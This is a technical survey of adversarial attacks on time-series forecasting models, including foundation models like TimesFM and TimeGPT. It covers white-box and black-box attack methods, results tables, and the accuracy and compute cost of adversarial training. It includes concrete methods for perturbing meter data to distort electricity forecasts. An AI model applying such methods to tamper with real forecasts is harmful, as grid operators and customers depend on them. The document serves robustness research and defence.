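# Adversarial pretraining and lighter defences for time-series forecasting models: cost, guarantees and gaps

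## Forecasting models, adversarial inputs and the two kinds of defence

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next month's sales, from a record of its past values. Grid operators use these forecasts to buy power, and retailers use them to order stock. The records often come from meters, sensors and data feeds that outsiders can tamper with. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the record, chosen with the model in mind, that can distort a forecast far more than random errors of the same size. Some defences retrain the model so that such changes affect it less, while others leave the model unchanged and filter or screen its input. Retraining is more thorough but takes much more computation, especially for the large general-purpose forecasters that have appeared since 2023.

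### Forecasters and foundation models

A forecasting model, or forecaster, predicts a sequence of future values from a window of recent ones. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) write L for the length of this look-back window and H for the forecast horizon, the number of steps ahead. With hourly data, L = 96 and H = 48 mean that the model uses the last four days to predict the next two. Some models return one number per future step (a point forecast), and others return a distribution.

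Traditionally, an analyst fitted a forecasting model to one dataset and used it only there. Developers instead train a time-series foundation model once, on a large and varied collection of series, and users apply it to new series without changing its parameters. This is called zero-shot forecasting. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a current example from Google Research, which has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. The model groups every 32 consecutive values into a patch, passes the patches through a transformer (the architecture behind language models) and returns nine quantiles for each future step.

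The first generation of Chronos, a rival family from Amazon, scales the series and rounds each value into one of a fixed set of bins, according to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025). The model then uses these bins as a language model uses words. The rounding leaves an attacker without a usable gradient.

### What the attacker can reach

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives one for electricity. The attacker controls or impersonates some smart meters and can send inputs to the forecaster and see its outputs, but has no access to its parameters. The attacker also knows that a defence is in place and how it works, though not its exact settings. The attacker wants to push the demand forecast outside the operator's tolerance, so that the operator buys the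 wrong amount of power or cuts off customers needlessly.

An attack that relies on this query-only access is black-box. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, consider this the realistic case for TimeGPT, a commercial foundation model that its maker, Nixtla, offers only through an online interface. A white-box attacker also has the model's parameters. This is plausible when a utility runs an open model such as TimesFM on its own machines, because anyone can download the public weights and test attacks on them.

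### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the true window, f the forecaster and δ the perturbation, a list of L small numbers that the attacker adds to x. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, put the attacker's problem in one line:

maximise σ · Loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

Here Loss is a forecasting error such as the mean squared error, y is a reference sequence and S is the set of permitted perturbations. Setting σ = +1 gives an untargeted attack, which moves the forecast away from y in any direction, and σ = −1 gives a targeted attack, which moves it towards a y the attacker chooses.

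Forecasting differs from image recognition, where most of these methods come from, in the choice of y. Someone attacking an image classifier already knows the right answer, but no real attacker knows the future values that a model is trying to forecast. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore replace those values with the model's own forecast on the clean window, as do Zhang and colleagues. Moving away from the clean forecast means moving away from the truth if that forecast is good, but can accidentally improve the forecast if it is poor.

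The set S encodes the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change at most a share r of the L time steps, and none of them by more than ε. They then multiply ε by the variance of the window so that one setting can serve series of different scales. This is slightly odd because variance has squared units. Converting a series from megawatts to kilowatts multiplies its values by a thousand and the permitted change by a million. For a series with variance one, ε = 1 allows a large change, a shift of a full standard deviation at every permitted step.

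### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box method. Each round updates the perturbation as follows:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇g(δ)) )

where g is the quantity the attacker wants to maximise. The attacker runs the model on x + δ and computes the gradient ∇g, which gives, for each past time step, the direction in which a small change would raise g. Only the sign of each entry counts. Every permitted step then moves up or down by the same amount α, and the projection Π returns the result to the budget by clipping entries larger than ε and zeroing those at forbidden steps. Suppose ε is 0.25 and α is 0.05, and the perturbation at one particular hour already stands at 0.22. If the gradient there is positive, the update gives 0.27 and the projection cuts it back to 0.25. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 such rounds per window.

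In the untargeted case, the attacker has to start from a small random perturbation. At δ = 0 the perturbed forecast equals the clean one, so the squared error between them and its gradient are both zero, and a gradient step would leave δ unchanged.

### Estimating a direction from queries

Without the parameters, an attacker can't compute the gradient directly but can estimate it by querying the model. Zeroth-order optimisation, one of the two black-box methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, raises a single past value slightly, then lowers it slightly, and divides the difference in g by the distance between the two values. This takes two queries per time step, so a full gradient for a window of 128 steps takes 256. The experiment allowed 500 queries in total, which may be why this method came out weakest. The other method, SimBA, is cruder but did better. It picks a random direction from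 a fixed set, tries a step forwards and then backwards, and keeps whichever raises g. Directions built from wavelets (short oscillations localised in time) worked better than changing single points.

Liu and colleagues designed their own variant, directional gradient approximation (DGA). The attacker picks a target, here Gaussian white noise with the mean and standard deviation of the input. The attacker queries the model on the clean window and again with a small random signal added, then checks whether the signal moved the forecast closer to the target. Dividing the difference in loss by the signal gives an estimate of the gradient, and the final perturbation is ε times the sign of that estimate. Since the difference in loss is a single number, the perturbation always has either the same signs as the random signal or the opposite signs, scaled to the full budget. One probe gives the attacker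 only one bit of information about the model, so it is a little surprising that the method sometimes works well.

Another shortcut is for attackers to compute the perturbation on their own model and reuse it against a different one. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) cites early work in which such perturbations carried over between small neural forecasters. It also notes a problem with nearly all existing attacks: they treat each window separately. A live forecaster runs on overlapping windows, so the same noon reading appears in both the one o'clock and two o'clock windows. Separate optimisation may require a different noon value in each, but a tampered meter reports only one. An attacker who can rewrite each window as it passes from the database to the model does not have this problem.

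### How far the forecasts move

Zhang and colleagues attacked six models on eight public datasets from energy, transport, weather, sales, health and web operations, mostly with windows of 128 steps. They measured damage by Relative Error Deviation (RED). For an untargeted attack it is

RED = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The error is the sum of absolute forecast errors divided by the sum of absolute true values. A RED of 0 means no effect, and a RED of 1 means that the error doubled. The paper's pseudocode uses the clean forecast as the reference here too, which would make the clean error zero; the published figures, one of them slightly negative, only make sense against the real future values.

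The table gives the lowest and highest RED across the eight datasets. Each RED value is averaged over sixteen budgets, with ε and r both ranging from 0.25 to 1.

| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (200M) | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| Chronos | no usable gradient | 0.05 to 1.11 |
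| TabPFN-TS | no usable gradient | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM has by far the highest RED values. On the solar-power dataset its clean error was 0.36, so a RED of 48.79 puts the error under attack at roughly 18, or about eighteen times the size of the values being forecast. An operator would surely notice an error that large. On US births the clean error was only 0.02, and a RED of 30 brings it to about 0.6, which is bad but much less extreme than the ratio suggests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RED overstates the attack's effect when the clean error is very low, and they plot absolute errors alongside it.

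On all eight datasets, SimBA, which has no access to the model's parameters, did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did. An attacker who knows more should do at least as much damage, so TimeMoE's low PGD figures probably reflect uninformative gradients rather than real resistance. UniTS is the only model that was fairly robust to both attacks, and Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its training on several tasks at once.

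The TimesFM result may depend on the model version and the set-up. Ma and colleagues attacked the later TimesFM 2.0, with 500 million parameters, on hourly consumption data from Northern Illinois. The mean absolute error was 0.257 on clean inputs, 0.425 under DGA, 0.534 after a single gradient step and 0.665 under PGD. The PGD figure corresponds to a RED of about 1.6, which is serious damage but far below 15. However, the attacks differed in both budget and goal. Ma and colleagues pulled the forecast towards zero, which limits the harm, while an attack that pushes the forecast away from its clean value has no such limit. In *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, a master's project at San José State University, Achar (2026) also used PGD to corrupt electricity forecasts from the newer TimesFM 2.5, altering only the most sensitive quarter of a 1,024-step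 window.

### Steering the forecast

A wildly wrong forecast invites suspicion, so targeted attacks are arguably the greater worry. Zhang and colleagues built targets by halving or doubling the clean forecast, flipping its sign, adding a steady drift, or shifting one segment. For targeted attacks, RED measures the share of the distance to the target that the attack closed. A value of 1 means the forecast reached the target, and a negative value means it ended up further away than it began.

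Against TimesFM, PGD closed 58% of the distance to the target for flipping and about 78 to 80% for drifts. Against Moirai, it closed about 48% for flipping and 60 to 64% for drifts. Shifting a single segment was much harder. PGD closed 27 to 47% of the distance against TimesFM and at most 19% against Moirai, and it moved the forecasts of UniTS and TimeMoE far in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the models tend to produce smooth continuations, which makes it difficult to change one stretch of a forecast without changing the rest. Larger budgets did not always help, because past some point the attack overshot its target.

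### Which inputs and models are most exposed

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the past time steps by the size of their gradients and found that the most sensitive ones clustered just before the forecast. By default, their attacker alters these steps when it has only a partial budget. With r = 0.25 and a window of 128 steps, that means only the last 32 readings.

Longer windows improved accuracy on clean data but made the attacks more damaging. When half the steps could be altered, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 steps raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. Part of this increase arises because the attacker could alter 256 readings in the longer window, compared with 64 in the shorter one. A comparison with the number of altered readings held fixed would be useful.

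Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to PGD, perhaps because extra parameters create more directions to exploit. TimesFM was the exception, with its 200-million-parameter version more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter one. The paper attributes this to the larger version's weaker clean forecasts, which make any relative increase in error look smaller. Model size made no consistent difference under SimBA.

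### When the attack barely works

Liu and colleagues set a much tighter budget, under which no reading may change by more than 2% of the dataset's mean, or 0.4 of a degree if the mean is 20 degrees. They gave each model 96 time steps, had it forecast the next 48, and compared DGA with random noise of the same strength. Their targets included TimeGPT and LLMTime, which writes the series as digits and has an ordinary language model continue it.

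Some attacks greatly increase forecasting error. On Istanbul traffic data, an attack raised the squared error of LLMTime running on GPT-4 from 0.805 to 1.417, while random noise raised it to 0.883. TimeGPT's error on exchange rates more than doubled under attack, from 0.256 to 0.578, while random noise raised it to 0.329.

Elsewhere in the same results, the attack had almost no effect. On ETTh1, a standard set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, TimeGPT's squared error rose from 0.059 to 0.060. On the Istanbul traffic data it rose from 1.890 to 1.918, about 1.5%. Sometimes random noise did more harm than the attack. On the companion set ETTh2, the error of iTransformer, a smaller forecaster trained on each dataset separately, reached 0.181 with noise and 0.179 with DGA. The results have no error bars, so differences in the third decimal place could easily be chance. Liu and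 colleagues write that the attack significantly degraded forecasts across all datasets, which is too strong for TimeGPT's result on ETTh1. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that an attacker with query access and a 2% budget can sometimes double a commercial foundation model's error and sometimes barely change it, depending on the model and the data.

Ma and colleagues got more consistent damage from DGA with a perturbation scale of 0.2. On Romanian electricity consumption, TimeGPT's mean absolute error rose from 0.154 to 0.423. But they made sure the attacks succeeded before testing their defence on them, which is sensible for evaluating a defence but makes the numbers a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed.

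### Changing the model or guarding its input

Ma and colleagues sort defences into model modification, input transformation and detection. The last two belong together in terms of the resources and model access they need, because both process inputs before they reach the forecaster and leave its parameters unchanged.

The main defence that changes the model is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the current version during training and trains it to forecast correctly despite the attacks. Developers can do this throughout a foundation model's pretraining (adversarial pretraining) or briefly afterwards (adversarial fine-tuning). Achar's project also changes the model, repairing the forecast by editing a single weight matrix.

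Input-level defences include filters that smooth the window, purifiers that try to reconstruct the clean series, and detectors that flag suspicious windows for the operator to deal with. Randomised smoothing combines forecasts from many noisy copies of the input. It falls somewhere between the two kinds of defence because it can leave the model's weights unchanged but needs many runs of the model for each forecast.

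Liu and colleagues favour defending the input. They argue that retrofitting a model like TimeGPT with adversarial training would often take months of computation, while filters and anomaly detectors need little computation and are particularly effective against black-box attacks. They tested neither claim. The argument about access is stronger. A TimeGPT customer cannot retrain the model, and the defender in Shi and colleagues' threat model must also work with frozen weights, so both can only defend the input. A utility that runs TimesFM on its own servers can retrain the model or defend the input, but its attacker can download the same weights and use PGD.

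## How adversarial training of a forecaster works

Ordinary training adjusts a forecaster's parameters, written θ, until its average error on past data is as low as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average error after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each window. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, write the objective as

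minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of Loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is ordinary training, so researchers call the whole a min-max problem.

### The training loop

1. Draw a batch of windows x from the historical data, with the values y that followed them.
2. For each window, run an attack such as PGD on the current model to find a damaging δ.
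3. Compute the loss on x + δ against the unchanged y, and update θ by one gradient step.
4. Discard the perturbations and return to step 1.

The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because one that increases the current model's error may have no effect after a few updates. Step 2 makes the method compute-intensive because each iteration of the attack needs its own pass through the model.

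In step 3 the developer treats δ as a constant, although it depends on θ. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss with δ fixed at its maximising value. The theorem applies only at the true maximum, which PGD only approximates. Xu and Teng used a network small enough to find the maximum by exact search. Their attacker blocks some weather inputs instead of altering them. The squared error is largest at either the highest or the lowest forecast the attacker can cause, so two searches per sample find the maximum.

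Developers differ in what they train on in step 3. Heinrich and colleagues used only perturbed inputs, while Xu and Teng added the loss on clean inputs to protect clean accuracy. Training can also start from an already trained model. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) describes a defence against missing data that starts from normally trained parameters and continues training on the most harmful gaps.

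### Choices specific to forecasting

A developer who trains on historical data knows the future values, so the true y is the natural reference. Using y also simplifies the search, because the forecast almost never equals y exactly and PGD therefore needs no random start. Heinrich and colleagues began from the clean window.

The alternative is to train against the model's own forecast on the clean input. *SIFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method for foundation models, does this by penalising the gap between forecasts on original and perturbed inputs. This kind of penalty measures only how far the forecast moves, so a model that always predicted the same number would score perfectly. The developer therefore has to add an ordinary accuracy loss, and can choose how to weight the two.

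Point forecasters usually train on squared error. A model that returns quantiles needs a loss that treats forecasts above and below the true value differently. For such a model, the worst perturbation depends on what the attacker wants. If an operator sets reserves by the upper quantile alone, the perturbation that moves this quantile most may not be the one that maximises the average loss. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, let the attacker target any statistic of the forecast distribution.

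Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked a forecaster based on the DeepAR model in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit. It predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next value, draws a random number from that distribution and feeds it back in to predict the following value. To find a perturbation, the attacker has to differentiate through these random draws. The score-function estimator multiplies the value of the targeted statistic on each sampled path by the gradient of that path's log-probability. It doesn't use the statistic's own gradient, and its estimates are very noisy. The reparametrisation estimator writes each draw as μ + ησ, where η is a standard normal number drawn in advance. With η fixed, the whole path is a smooth function of the input, so it has an ordinary gradient. Dang-Nhu and colleagues found reparametrisation more effective on both stock trading and electricity data. Neither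 estimator would help with the rounded inputs of the first Chronos models.

**Input normalisation.** Many forecasters rescale each window by its own mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x, and undo this at the end. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, give the simplest version as

x̃ = (x − μ_x) / σ_x,  forecast = σ_x · f(x̃) + μ_x

A perturbation also changes μ_x and σ_x. Raising every reading by ε raises μ_x by ε and leaves x̃ unchanged, so the forecast rises by exactly ε, a shift that no training can remove. A single false spike increases σ_x, which compresses all the other normalised readings and rescales the forecast. Training covers neither effect if the developer adds perturbations after the normalisation, so the developer has to perturb the raw window and pass the gradient through the mean and the standard deviation.

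Berthelier and colleagues also found that models forecast better when the training loss is in normalised units. With a week of hourly electricity data as input and a one-day horizon, the squared error fell from 0.93 to 0.59. The normalised error is the original error divided by σ_x. If adversarial training takes σ_x from the perturbed window, a perturbation that inflates σ_x makes the error look smaller, so the search may miss perturbations that cause large errors in megawatts. Computing the loss with σ_x from the clean window avoids this.

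*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* sets the perturbation budget at 10% of each reading, so a solar reading of zero at night cannot be changed. The budget also depends on the units, since 10% of 20 degrees Celsius is 2 degrees, while 10% of the same temperature in kelvins is 29 kelvins.

Heinrich and colleagues used physics to choose ε, the limit on the size of a perturbation. Their value of 0.15 in standardised units is about 0.5 metres per second of wind speed, which should change a reference turbine's output by at most 10% of its rated power. A foundation model trains on thousands of unlike series, so no single physical limit suits them all, and a multiple of each window's standard deviation is probably the most practical choice. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, set no limit on size and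 allow any change that does not trigger a detector.

The loop normally perturbs overlapping windows separately, so the same reading can be changed differently in each window. The model therefore also learns to withstand changes that a tampered meter could not produce, which may reduce its accuracy without improving its defence against this attacker. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* describes a search that keeps the changes consistent by adding up the gradients from every window that contains a given reading. On the ETTh1 transformer data, this search raised the squared error of four models by 10.9% on average. PGD raised it by 4.6% when its perturbations were made consistent by picking one at random for each reading. A developer could use the same gradient-summing search in step 2 of the loop.

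### A linear forecaster, worked in full

For a linear forecaster, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Linear forecasters are also competitive with deep models. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) cites work in which a simple linear model with instance normalisation outperformed most deep models on standard datasets.

Let the forecast for one future step be w·x, the sum of each past reading times its weight, and let r = w·x − y be the clean error. The perturbation changes the error to r + w·δ. Each reading can contribute at most ε|w_i| to this change, and the attacker gets the full amount from every reading at once by choosing

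δ_i = ε · sign(r) · sign(w_i)

All the contributions then push the error further from zero. They add up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst squared error is

(|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖₁)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the general version for other ways of measuring the perturbation. The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the other two penalise the sum of absolute weights, as the standard regression method Lasso does. On a medical dataset with ten input variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that increasing the budget shrank the weights in almost the same way as increasing the Lasso penalty.

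For classifiers, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that the penalty can disappear once the model is confident enough. With squared error, a penalty of ε²‖w‖₁² remains even when the clean forecast is perfect (r = 0).

Now compare two simple rules. The mean of L past readings gives each a weight of 1/L, so the absolute weights sum to 1 and the attacker can move the forecast by at most ε. The other rule extends the last slope h steps ahead:

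x_L + h(x_L − x_{L−1}) = (1 + h)·x_L − h·x_{L−1}

A forecaster that extends a straight line through the last two readings to h steps ahead multiplies the last reading by 1 + h and the one before it by −h. The absolute values of these weights sum to 1 + 2h. At h = 10 the weights are 11 and −10, so an attacker who raises the last reading by ε and lowers the one before it by ε moves the forecast by 21ε.

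### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Suppose demand is rising by 1 megawatt (MW) per hour. Four rules forecast it ten hours ahead from a window of 21 hourly readings, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 1 MW. The table gives each rule's clean error and worst error under attack, in MW, both when demand has been rising throughout the window and when it was flat until the last hour.

| Rule | Sum of absolute weights | Steady rise: clean / worst | New rise: clean / worst |
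|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the window | 1 | 20 / 21 | 11 / 12 |
| Repeat the last reading | 1 | 10 / 11 | 10 / 11 |
| Extend the slope of the last hour | 21 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 21 |
| Extend the slope of the whole window | 2 | 0 / 2 | 9.5 / 11.5 |

When a series rises steadily, a forecaster can be robust without losing accuracy on clean data. Extending the slope of the whole window gives a perfect clean forecast, and its weights of 1.5 and −0.5 limit how far an attacker can shift it. In general, a forecast h steps ahead from a slope measured over k steps has absolute weights that sum to 1 + 2h/k, so a longer baseline is safer.

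The new rise is different because only the last reading shows any sign of it. The only rule that forecasts it correctly is also the most vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training would favour repeating the last reading, which misses a real rise by 10 MW. The attacker can fake such a rise, and a forecaster that responds to a real 1 MW change in the last reading must also respond to a false one.

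Ribeiro and colleagues show that once the perturbation budget passes a threshold that depends on the data, adversarial training sets every weight to zero and the model ignores its input. A linear forecaster with instance normalisation cannot have all-zero weights, because its effective weights always sum to one. The most robust forecasts it can make are weighted averages of past readings.

The penalty can also improve accuracy on clean data, because random meter errors disturb the last-hour slope too. If these errors are independent with standard deviation s, they add an error with a standard deviation of about 15s to the forecast ten hours ahead. When recent slopes are mostly noise, a model that relies on them less will forecast better with or without an attacker.

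The exposure of the last-hour slope grows in proportion to the horizon, but exposure can grow much faster in models that forecast recursively. Anand and Pappas analysed a simplified linear version of such a model. They found that the bound on the damage grows exponentially with the horizon if the recursion is unstable, meaning that small deviations grow from one step to the next.

### Early results on small forecasters

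Heinrich and colleagues trained two kinds of wind-power forecaster with the full loop, using 100 PGD steps per update. A convolutional network (CNN) predicted output for all of Germany from weather maps, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a recurrent model that reads a series step by step) predicted output for single wind farms.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) attacked two LSTMs. One predicts a household's power use from four years of readings, averaged to about 1,400 daily values. The other predicts how many days a hard disk has left before it fails, from nine years of sensor records published by the storage company Backblaze. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start.

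The table gives root mean squared errors, which for wind are percentages of installed capacity. The attack is PGD for the wind models and BIM for the other two, whose ranges cover five attack budgets. Their defence is data augmentation, the better of the two defences that Krishan and colleagues tried.

| Model | Clean: original → defended | Attacked: original → defended |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, German wind power | 5.24 → 6.22 | 46.18 → 7.77 |
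| LSTM, single wind farms | 12.90 → 13.24 | 15.30 → 14.99 |
| LSTM, household power | 0.076 → 0.080 | 0.129–0.458 → 0.086–0.107 |
| LSTM, hard disks | 0.072 → 0.013 | 0.134–0.361 → 0.013 |

The CNN result is the clearest case for adversarial training, which raised the clean error by about a fifth and cut the error under attack by five sixths. It also protected the CNN against targeted attacks, which were not part of the training, though less completely. The LSTM for wind farms had little to gain because the attack barely hurt it. The linear formula may explain why the CNN was more vulnerable. The attacker can shift 8,500 cells in each weather map, and many small weights can add up to a large sum, whereas the LSTM reads only a short series of wind speeds.

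A study of solar forecasts cited in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) also found that adversarial training increased robustness but reduced accuracy. For traffic forecasting, *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that adversarial training methods designed for static data such as images were unsuited to attacks that change over time, and that a learned rule for choosing the training examples worked better.

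Krishan and colleagues report that their defences cut errors by up to 72% on the household data and 95% on the hard disks. These figures need some caution. The augmentation defence adds perturbed examples to the dataset and trains on the result. It is simpler than the loop above because it does not recompute the examples as the model changes. They also do not state whether they generated new perturbations to attack the defended models or reused those made for the original models. Reused perturbations would be a much easier test.

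Another problem with the hard-disk result is that the defended model's error on clean data was less than a fifth of the original's, which suggests that the original was poorly trained and that much of the 95% comes from better forecasting in general. The attacker could also make large changes to the household data, up to 0.25 on inputs that ran from 0 to 1, although the paper describes these changes as almost imperceptible.

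Their second defence, layer-wise training, runs each batch through the model twice and perturbs the gradients inside each layer on the second run. It usually helped, but less than augmentation. On the hard disks with the smallest FGSM budget, it raised the error from 0.124 with no defence to 0.125 and 0.142 for its two variants. Krishan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between their average training budget of 7 and the test budget of 3.

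In a later study of the same household data, *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacked fewer than 10% of time steps and produced errors on those steps up to 2.17 times as large as with Krishan and colleagues' method, which attacks every step. It chose steps where the model's prediction interval was unusually wide. Some of these steps were probably hard to forecast anyway, because a wide interval normally indicates uncertainty, although the paper treats it as a sign of confidence.

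### A newer adversarially trained forecaster

Anand and Pappas trained Spacetime, a state-space model, which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. They first trained it normally, then repeatedly attacked batches of 1,000 windows and fine-tuned the model on the attacked windows. Each attack followed the gradient until one more gradient step would have set off the detector.

On one customer's electricity use, the clean error fell from 48.2 to about 46.3, which Anand and Pappas attribute to less overfitting. They do not give the original model's error under attack on this dataset, so the gain in robustness is unknown. Their main reported result is an improvement of about 10% over training with an ordinary size limit, measured as error per unit of attack size (0.35 against 0.39). The model with the lower ratio had the larger absolute error under attack, 225 against 154, because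 its detector let through a bigger attack.

Results on three other datasets include the missing comparison. The figures are mean absolute errors before and after adversarial training.

| Dataset | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 |

Retraining reduced the error under attack in all three cases, by 3 to 16%. But on river flow, the attack added 1.4 to the original model's error and 2.8 to the retrained model's, so the retrained model was more accurate but also more sensitive to the attack. On births, the attack had almost no effect on either model. Only the traffic data show the usual trade-off, in which the model loses a little accuracy on clean data and becomes a little more robust, and this gain is tiny compared with the German wind CNN's.

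A weak inner search may be part of the explanation. Anand and Pappas also designed an attack that needs no gradients and scales the whole window up or down as far as a detector allows. They tested it on the original models, using a detector based on forecast error. It raised the error on births to 922, compared with about 380 under PGD, and did nearly four times as much damage as PGD on traffic. Adversarial training prepares a model only for perturbations that the search in step 2 finds, and here the search missed much worse ones. Anand and Pappas did not report how the retrained models perform under the scaling attack.

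## What adversarial pretraining costs

Nearly all the extra computation in adversarial training comes from searching for a damaging perturbation at every update. Liu and colleagues consider this impractical for large pretrained forecasters because pretraining already takes a lot of computation, and an attack inside every iteration would multiply it. They also argue that retrofitting a model like TimeGPT would require large changes to the training pipeline. They estimate that this would take months but give no measurement or citation. Developers have published enough about their training runs to check the estimate.

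### Counting the operations

Let N be the number of parameters. A token is one unit of input to the transformer, which in TimesFM is a patch of 32 readings. The forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about 4N, with 2N to carry the gradient back through the layers and 2N to work out how each weight should change. Ordinary training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

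An attack step needs the gradient at the input but not the weight gradients, so it costs 2N forwards and 2N backwards. With K attack steps before each update, the cost relative to ordinary training is

(4K + 6) / 6 = 1 + 2K/3

Training with ten attack steps takes 46N of compute, 7.7 times the 6N needed for standard training. The more common estimate counts each attack step as a full forward and backward pass, which gives a multiplier of K + 1 = 11. That is correct if the training code computes weight gradients during the attack and discards them.

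Long inputs also raise the factor towards 11. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another, multiplies activations by activations, so it has no weight gradients to skip. For a standard transformer with 20 layers of width 1,024, the factor for ten steps is about 7.9 with 512 tokens per window and 9.6 with 8,192 tokens.

The 6ND rule is an approximation. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) compares it with a count of the actual operations for four models. The count was 2.09 times the 6ND estimate for a model with 7.1 million parameters, but only 1.05 times for one with 116 million. The rule ignores components outside the main encoder, which account for a smaller share of the compute as the encoder grows.

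### TimesFM

Das, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, describe the first TimesFM, which has 200 million parameters. Its training windows held up to 512 readings, or 16 tokens. Each update used 4,096 windows, and the run had 1.5 million updates:

4,096 × 16 × 1.5 million ≈ 98 billion tokens

6 × 200 million × 98 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

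This is a slight overestimate, because weekly and monthly series had shorter windows. The run took two days on 16 Google TPU v5e cores, which implies about 43 trillion operations per second per core, a plausible rate for this hardware.

The table gives the time for the same run with adversarial training. The lower figure in each range is the time if the weight gradients are skipped, and the higher one is the time with full passes.

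| Attack steps per update | Cost relative to ordinary training | TimesFM on the same 16 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 to 2 | 3 to 4 days |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 6 to 8 days |
| 10 | 7.7 to 11 | 15 to 22 days |
| 40 | 28 to 41 | 55 to 82 days |
| 100 | 68 to 101 | 135 to 202 days |

Pretraining a model of this size with ten attack steps would therefore take weeks on 16 cores, not months. It would take months with 100 steps, the number Heinrich and colleagues used on their much smaller wind-power models. Sixteen cores is also a modest setup. On 64 cores, the ten-step run would take four to six days if speed increased in proportion to the number of cores.

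### Smaller and larger models

Several other developers have published training times. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports 3.6 to 6.5 hours on one H200 GPU for two small foundation models. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) presents PatchTST-FM, a plain transformer that forecasts about as well as the leading models. A full training run took 18 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and 6.5 hours after the developers switched to a faster attention routine and stopped processing padding. *Chronos* (2024) reports 8 to 63 hours for the first Chronos family on one rented machine with eight A100 GPUs, at a cost of $252 to $2,066.

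| Model | Ordinary training | With ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small models in *Scale-Invariant Training* | 4 to 7 hours, one GPU | 28 to 72 hours |
| PatchTST-FM | 6.5 to 18 hours, eight GPUs | 2 to 8 days |
| TimesFM (200M) | 2 days, 16 TPU cores | 15 to 22 days |
| Largest Chronos | 63 hours, eight GPUs | 20 to 29 days |

Adversarially pretraining the largest Chronos model would cost about $16,000 to $23,000, compared with $2,066 for standard pretraining. This estimate is hypothetical because Chronos rounds its inputs, which leaves PGD without a usable gradient, so the developer would need a different attack. A university group with one good GPU could easily pretrain the small models this way, and many companies could afford to do so for PatchTST-FM.

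Liu and colleagues have a better case for the biggest forecasters. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the monitoring company Datadog. The largest has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 5.04 trillion readings in patches of 32. The 6ND rule gives 2.4 × 10²¹ operations for that training, 20 times as many as for TimesFM. On TimesFM's 16 cores, ordinary training would take 40 days and ten-step adversarial training 10 to 14 months. Datadog clearly used more hardware, because Khwaja and colleagues give each model's training time in days. Ten-step adversarial training would lengthen a four-day run to between 31 and 44 days.

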